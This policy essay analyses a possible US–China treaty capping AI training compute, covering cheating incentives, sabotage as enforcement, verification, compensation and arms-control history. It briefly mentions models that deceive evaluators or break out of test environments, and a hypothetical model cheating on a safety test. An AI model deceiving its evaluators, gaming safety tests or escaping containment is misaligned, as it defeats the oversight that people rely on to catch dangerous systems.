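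Scher and colleagues mention simpler versions. American and Chinese officials could install switches that would permanently shut down each other's data centers, or the two countries could put important data centers in third countries that could seize them if a party withdrew. The draft treaty includes neither. Both would restrain a leading state more than a vote would, but a switch that destroys chips for good is hard to use in response to anything less than the end of the treaty.

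### When cheating would pay

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep to an agreement. Each can comply or secretly cheat. If both comply, each gets 1. If one cheats, the other eventually finds out and abandons the agreement too, and they race. The race may end in a catastrophe, which gives both 0. Otherwise one side wins and gets W, and the loser gets 0. A state has no reason to cheat first if

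W × (1 − d) × q < 1

where d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first state to cheat would win if there were no catastrophe. The left side is what cheating is worth on average. Dividing by W × (1 − d) gives the highest q at which the agreement still holds.

| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (d) | Agreement holds if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
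| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% |

The first row is Aarne and Petrie's main example. W might be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if they mainly wanted to keep what they had. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. For d, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

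Aarne and Petrie say an agreement is stable for any q if d exceeds 1/W, but their own inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W. The difference is large for a state that badly wants to win. If W is 4, their stated threshold is 25%, while the correct one is 75%.

The example also treats the two states as equals, which leaves out the difficulty of binding a leader. Suppose W is 1.5 and d is 10%, but the United States would have an 80% chance of winning if it cheated first and China only 55%. Cheating is then worth 1.08 to the United States and 0.74 to China, so the United States leaves and China stays. The United States would stay only if it believed the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%.

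Quick detection lowers q because the other side can start racing sooner. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement based on reporting would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. A state that catches its rival cheating can put its own chips to unrestricted use at once if they only report, whereas if they enforce the rules, it first has to find a way around the enforcement while its rival builds a lead. This partly undercuts the case for using automatic enforcement to make the consequences equal. However, when a reporting agreement collapses, huge numbers of unrestricted chips become available for a race on the same day.

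Aarne and Petrie acknowledge several simplifications. In the model, losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, though most governments would rather lose a race than have AI destroy their country. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in the first row falls from 74% to 68%. Any detected breach also ends the agreement in the model. Real governments would face many doubtful cases, such as one refused inspection, and a state that had cheated could try to rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive checks for a while.

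### What others could do to the strongest party

The first response to a breach is to stop complying as well, which works best between equals. If the United States broke a training cap and China did the same, the United States would start the resulting race with about seven times as much AI computing power, so the threat might not deter it. A smaller response could be more useful, such as a treaty provision that lets the injured side match each forbidden run with one of the same size. This would deny the violator an advantage without ending the agreement, but every matching run would add to the danger that the cap was meant to reduce.

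A state that left the treaty openly would also need to face consequences. The draft requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to disable its large chip clusters or place them under control approved by the Executive Council. Other states could put enough pressure on India to make it comply, but none could make the United States give up its chips.

Export controls depend on who supplies whom. The United States already restricts China's access to chips and chipmaking tools as part of ordinary competition, so the existing restrictions can't deter a new breach. It could still threaten tighter controls or offer to lift some. If the United States were the violator, the suppliers with the most influence would be in Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, which all rely on American protection. China could restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025. Either cutoff would work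 slowly, because the United States could keep training with the chips it has.

Financial sanctions would be hard to use against a leading state. Washington can threaten to cut foreign banks off from the dollar, and Beijing can threaten to restrict access to its huge market. Malaysia, for example, depends on both and would probably avoid punishing either. Sanctions on a leading state would work only if several large economies imposed them together and accepted retaliation.

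Sabotage is the only response a rival could make without votes, allies or the victim's cooperation. AI Frontiers suggests it as a fallback if the United States or China refuses inspections or later withdraws access. The other state could sabotage key chip suppliers, corrupt the data in a training run, or attack the chips with malicious software. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a broader version of this argument, which they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". They reasoned that a state trying to dominate others through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, and that this expectation could deter it.

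The draft treaty would make such attacks legal among its members. Any member with credible evidence of a serious breach could take protective action without prior approval, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, again by consensus. The United States could therefore bomb a data center in Malaysia and veto a finding that it had overreacted. Malaysia would have the same right to attack one in Texas but not the means. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are similarly lopsided. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 were all attacks on states without nuclear weapons.

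An attack on the United States or China could start a war, whatever the treaty said about retaliation. AI Frontiers itself lists a spiral of retaliatory sabotage among the dangers of an AI race. Secret cyberattacks might be less provocative, but a victim that didn't know why its training run had failed might start it again. Corrupting the data could also leave a powerful model with faults its owner didn't know about.

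False alarms are another objection. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and intelligence agencies would detect 80% of violations but also raise a false alarm in 5% of honest years. A government that attacked after every alarm would then hit a compliant state more often than a cheating one. It would need a second, independent check before acting, such as a challenge inspection that the accused could not veto.

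## What would make equal burdens acceptable to Washington and Beijing?

The United States would give up more than China under an equal cap on AI training, because it is ahead. Washington would want something in return, and it would have to believe that China was complying. Beijing would have to believe that the cap was not meant to keep China behind permanently. Each government has things the other wants, including chips, trade and access to models, but these will probably not be enough unless both also see uncontrolled AI as a danger to themselves.

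### What Washington wants and fears

American officials mostly describe AI as a race the United States must win. In June 2026 Bessent said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September Trump dismissed calls for new rules and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). The same month he called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax".

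He sounded more flexible on 8 November, after his party's losses in the midterm elections. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, and he offered to work with Democrats on them. But he did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also said in the interview that China has no guardrails, a remark that Financial Express used as the title of *'China has no guardrails'*. That is wrong, since China has binding rules for AI services that companies offer to the public. But American inspectors can't check whether Chinese companies follow them.

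Many in Washington also expect to lose from any deal. They believe Beijing gets easier terms by presenting itself as the weaker party, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated with the Obama administration on cybersecurity. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

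American companies fear for their secrets, and those that believe Chinese developers are already copying their models will fight hard against admitting Chinese inspectors. In April the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, but it did not say that Beijing approved. Three US security agencies repeated the charge in September. China's Commerce Ministry called it groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

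The US Senate is a further obstacle, because a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it. Even after the Republican losses, a treaty with China would need many Republican votes. A president could instead ask both houses of Congress for a simple majority, as Nixon did for the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972. A president could also make a political promise without a vote, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

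Commitments sometimes last without ratification. The Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1999, but the United States has continued to observe the ban. An AI agreement would be harder to carry out without ratification, because Congress would probably have to pass laws before Chinese inspectors could enter private data centers.

### What Beijing wants and fears

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He was more encouraged by the agreement that November to keep AI out of nuclear command, which he said proved the two countries could do something on AI.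 But that promise was easy to make because it took nothing away from either country's AI industry.

Beijing had new grounds for suspicion in September 2026. In an essay, Anthropic head Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep restricting chip sales to keep the United States ahead. The Chinese Foreign Ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

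Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the ministry was objecting to the way Amodei described China and had taken no position on any particular way to slow AI down. That seems right, and it means Beijing has not ruled out a cap. But Zhao also expects Beijing to judge any safety proposal partly by how it would affect the competition. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would even look like if Washington also denied China advanced chips.

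Inspections also raise the question of sovereignty. Chinese regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms, but Zhao points out that no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a Chinese laboratory while it trains a model. Whole-lab inspection would therefore give American officials access that Beijing has not given its own independent experts.

Specialists disagree about how much China would give up under a cap. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says the Chinese see "multiple races" and care most about putting AI to work in factories and robots. If so, Beijing could ask why it should open its data centers to stop something that only American companies are attempting. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, thinks China trails because it lacks chips, not because it has chosen a different goal. If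 Remler is right, Beijing would be giving up a real ambition and would want more in return.

### A danger to both

Both governments have more reason to fear AI than they had in 2024. The Trump administration began exploring an emergency channel with Beijing after Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. China's latest official safety framework lists among its risks models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, much the same worries that the Chinese delegation dismissed in Geneva.

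In Aarne and Petrie's model of an AI race, a state has less reason to cheat if it thinks the race could end in catastrophe. But a rival's warning is poor evidence of that danger. If Washington reported that an American laboratory's model had tried to cheat on a safety test, Chinese officials might suspect a trick to make them slow down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a data center that keeps verifiable records could prove that such an incident happened. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would be much more useful if it could carry this kind of proof.

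Fear of accidents doesn't necessarily lead to a cap, though. Zhao expects cooperation to be easiest on reporting incidents, AI agents that nobody controls, and misuse by criminals. The two governments can work together on all of these while their companies train ever larger models. They would accept a cap only if they thought the larger models were themselves the danger, and Trump said in November that the risks were manageable.

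### A slow start, with exits

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. That is a reason to start small. Aarne and Petrie describe an informal first step in which each side shows that its companies follow a shared practice, such as a set of safety tests. If trusted chips were scarce, the two sides could use them only to test finished models. They could later add chip counts, and then a cap.

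Small steps also reduce the temptation to cheat. Suppose a full agreement is worth 10 to a state that keeps it and 14 to a state that cheats while its rival complies. If the agreement takes effect all at once, a state gains 4 by cheating. If it takes effect in five equal phases, a state that cheats in the first gets only 2.8 and loses the benefits of the other four.

In the fifth and final phase, complying is worth 2 and cheating is worth 2.8, and a cheater has no later benefits to lose. A rival who foresees this will want to leave in the fourth phase, and the same reasoning then undermines the third. The agreement should therefore have no final phase, and its benefits should continue for as long as both sides comply.

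Exit points would make an agreement easier to sign, but they would benefit the United States more, because it would return to the race with far more computing power than China. The U.S. lead in chips would also keep growing while the agreement was phased in. Beijing would therefore probably want an early limit on the largest training runs, even if other parts of the agreement came later.

Delayed disclosure would help protect trade secrets. An American laboratory could commit to its records now and open them to inspectors later, when Chinese developers might have found the same methods anyway. But a large site can finish a forbidden run in weeks, so chip counts and training totals must be disclosed without delay.

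Delay is less useful to China, because American officials could still use the name of a dealer who smuggles chips, or of a foreign company that supplies a Chinese chip factory, after several years.

### Chips, trade and access to models

Chips are Washington's most obvious offer, but for now it is tightening export controls. The American rule of 16 November requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the limits on sales to China would continue, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Trump suggested he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years,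 once better ones exist.

A treaty could make such sales depend on compliance. For example, the United States could release a batch of 75,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $2.3 billion at 2025 prices, every three months, but only if the latest inspections had gone well. One batch could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about four days, so the chips would have to go to sites that inspectors were already watching. China would have a reason to comply because it would lose later batches if it cheated.

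This reason will weaken as Chinese chips improve, and Beijing may care more about chipmaking machines. Washington would be unwise to offer the machines early, because they would help China produce chips outside the agreement.

Trade is easier to bargain over. The two governments have agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that the two sides could make progress more easily on farm goods than on AI or chips. China could offer larger farm purchases or a steady supply of rare earths in return for an American signature on an AI agreement.

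If trade benefits are tied to the AI rules, a quarrel over soybeans could halt the inspections. The agreement should therefore let a breach of the AI rules suspend the trade benefits, but not let a trade dispute suspend the inspections.

The leading state could also share its models. Aarne and Petrie describe running an American model on protected chips in China. Chinese users could not extract the weights or remove the safeguards, and the American side could not see how they used the model or take it back. The owner could charge a market price. The arrangement would partly address the fear that Washington could cut China off.

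But user privacy makes distillation easy. If the American company can't see the questions, it can't tell whether someone is asking millions of them to train a copy of the model. Limiting the number of answers would slow the copying but also make the model less useful. China also gains less from such an offer than India would, because its own models are only about half a year behind American ones.

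### Two kinds of guarantee

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two promises a leading state could make. A balance-of-power guarantee is a promise not to get too far ahead. A sovereignty guarantee is a promise not to use a lead to threaten other states' independence, above all by making their nuclear weapons useless as a deterrent. Leading states would much prefer to give the sovereignty guarantee, because they could keep most of AI's benefits.

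States that trail in AI have good reason to ask for a balance of power rather than promises about particular weapons. Suppose Washington promised not to build AI-guided missile defenses that could stop a Chinese nuclear strike, and Beijing in return let American AI advance. Ten years later, the threat to China might come from a technology that nobody had thought of in 2026. By then China would be far behind and have little to bargain with.

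A sovereignty guarantee is also very hard to verify. Inspectors can look for missile interceptors, which are large, but to rule out unforeseen weapons they would have to watch a country's whole research effort. Aarne and Petrie mention military drones that verifiably won't carry out attacks, but call this one of their most speculative ideas. It isn't clear what should count as defense, since an army may strike an enemy's missiles to protect itself.

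States could guarantee the balance of power in several ways:

| Method | How hard it is to verify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Fairly easy with the right hardware | Better algorithms, and AI that helps to find them |
| Cap on total chips | Needs only good tracking of chips | Better algorithms |
| Cap on what models can do | Very hard, because a developer could hide abilities from the tests | Running far more copies of an allowed model |
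| Veto over each other's largest projects | Hard to design | Blackmail over other disputes |
| One joint project for all advanced AI | Needs proof that nobody is working outside it | Who controls the project |

The guarantee China would prefer is easier to check, but the one the United States would prefer is easier to give. A cap on training compute, with no cap on chips, lies between them. Neither country could train far larger models than the other, but American companies could still serve more customers and earn more from AI.

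Beijing might find even this too generous to the United States, which could use its extra chips to run AI systems that look for better algorithms. Beijing could reasonably ask to limit such automated research too, though inspectors would find that limit much harder to check.

### Paying unequally for an equal rule

The model of an AI race can also show when compensation would work. In the earlier example, racing was worth 1.08 to the United States, slightly more than the 1 that each state gets from a lasting agreement. China would have only a 20% chance of winning a race that didn't end in catastrophe, so racing was worth 0.27 to China. China therefore gains 0.73 from the agreement, so it could give the United States 0.2 and both would still do better than by racing.

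Compensation can't rescue every deal. If W is the value of winning and d is the chance of catastrophe, the race is worth W × (1 − d) to the two states together, however the odds divide between them. The agreement is worth 2 to them together, so some payment will satisfy both only if

W × (1 − d) < 2

If winning is worth 3 and the risk is 10%, the left side is 2.7 and no payment is large enough. The left side falls below 2 once both governments put the risk above one in three. Inducements therefore work only if both governments think the shared danger is high enough. They work best when each side gives what it values least. For instance, a guaranteed supply of rare earths may be worth more to the United States than China loses by providing it.

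Compensation for accepting equal burdens should come in stages, because benefits delivered in full at signing would not stop the United States from cheating a year later. Each side should also offer the other benefits that lie outside the inspection rules. If Washington received a larger quota of exempt military chips, the rules would no longer be equal.

A treaty with equal limits can still involve unequal payment. START set the same limits for both sides, but in the 1990s the United States paid for much of the dismantling of former Soviet missiles. A stronger state paying a weaker one is easier to defend at home than the reverse. Chinese leaders could hardly be seen to pay the United States to sign, since Chinese schoolbooks still teach the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed in the nineteenth century. Compensating it through a separate trade deal would be less embarrassing.

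### How political change can open the way

States have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that rivals are more likely to reach these agreements when domestic politics in one country makes the others less sure of what it will do. A new leader, a scandal or a lost election can have this effect. She argues that the same uncertainty helps determine how closely the parties inspect each other.

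She describes two paths to an agreement. States that already trust each other can cooperate informally, and when they become less sure of each other, they hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring. States that expect each other to cheat usually sign nothing. If they become less sure that the other will cheat, they may risk an agreement, but only with intrusive monitoring.

In an invented example, a state gains 1 from a deal if its rival complies and loses 2 if the rival cheats. Inspections reduce that loss to 0.5, but the state loses 0.2 in money and secrets by accepting them.

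| Chance that the rival complies | Deal without inspections | Deal with inspections | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.65 | Light monitoring or none |
| 50% | −0.50 | 0.05 | Intrusive inspections |
| 10% | −1.70 | −0.55 | No deal |

The INF Treaty followed the riskier path. In late 1986, Soviet advisers studied Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections, and wondered what they meant for American policy. In September 1987, Reagan's own advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Three months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with the most intrusive inspections they had ever accepted.

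The situation in late 2026 looks similar. After the Republicans lost the midterms and Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that the timing mattered. She noted that many Americans now opposed new data centers and wanted stronger rules for AI, but she was unsure whether the federal government would act. If Vaynman's argument is right, any cap that Washington and Beijing agree on will probably come with demanding inspections, because each expects the other to cheat.

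Political change can also end agreements. A government unsure what the next American president will do may decide to wait. Vaynman explains when states turn to arms control, but she assumes that they can gain from it, which sceptics dispute.

### The case against arms control

The best-known sceptic was the strategist Colin Gray, who wrote *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* in 1992. He argued that hostile states arm because of their political quarrels, so they will not give up weapons that matter to them while the quarrels last, and they no longer need a treaty once the quarrels end.

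The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank, continues this tradition. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) examines a century of American practice and finds that officials repeatedly make the mistake of assuming that rivals think as they do, that others will follow American restraint, and that other governments will keep their word, while the United States observes even the "spirit" of its treaties. The Soviet Union greatly increased its warheads after the 1972 agreements, and China built up its nuclear forces after the Cold War while the United States cut back.

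In his foreword, Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, adds that Washington hesitates to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiations.

This is a serious objection when applied to AI. American companies would obey a cap, because American courts, journalists and the companies' own employees would expose them if they didn't. China could train a forbidden model in secret. American officials might see signs of it and say little to avoid spoiling the next summit, and the United States would learn that it had lost its lead when it was too late to recover. The Geneva talks also look like what Dodge calls mirror-imaging, since the Americans arrived expecting the Chinese to share their fear of runaway AI.

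Much of this evidence concerns agreements with weak checks or large gaps. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, one of Dodge's cases, renounced war but had no inspectors. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so the Soviet buildup was largely legal. The United States had itself begun putting several warheads on its missiles in 1970. These cases show that negotiators can leave out what matters most. They are much weaker evidence about treaties with inspections, such as the INF Treaty, whose most serious known violation came after the inspections had ended.

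That treaty is also a problem for Gray's argument. The officials in Miami asked for strict inspections because they doubted Soviet intentions. Gray could reply that the Cold War was already ending in 1987, which is true in hindsight, but the officials didn't know that.

The sceptics have a stronger case about what happens after a breach. Inspectors can report a hidden training run, but they can't make a president respond. Payne endorses Dodge's proposal for a "Red Team", a group of officials whose job is to challenge the government's own assumptions about a treaty. An AI agreement could give each side a Red Team that sees the inspection reports and must tell the legislature when it thinks the rival is cheating. This might also win over some of the US senators whose votes a treaty would need.
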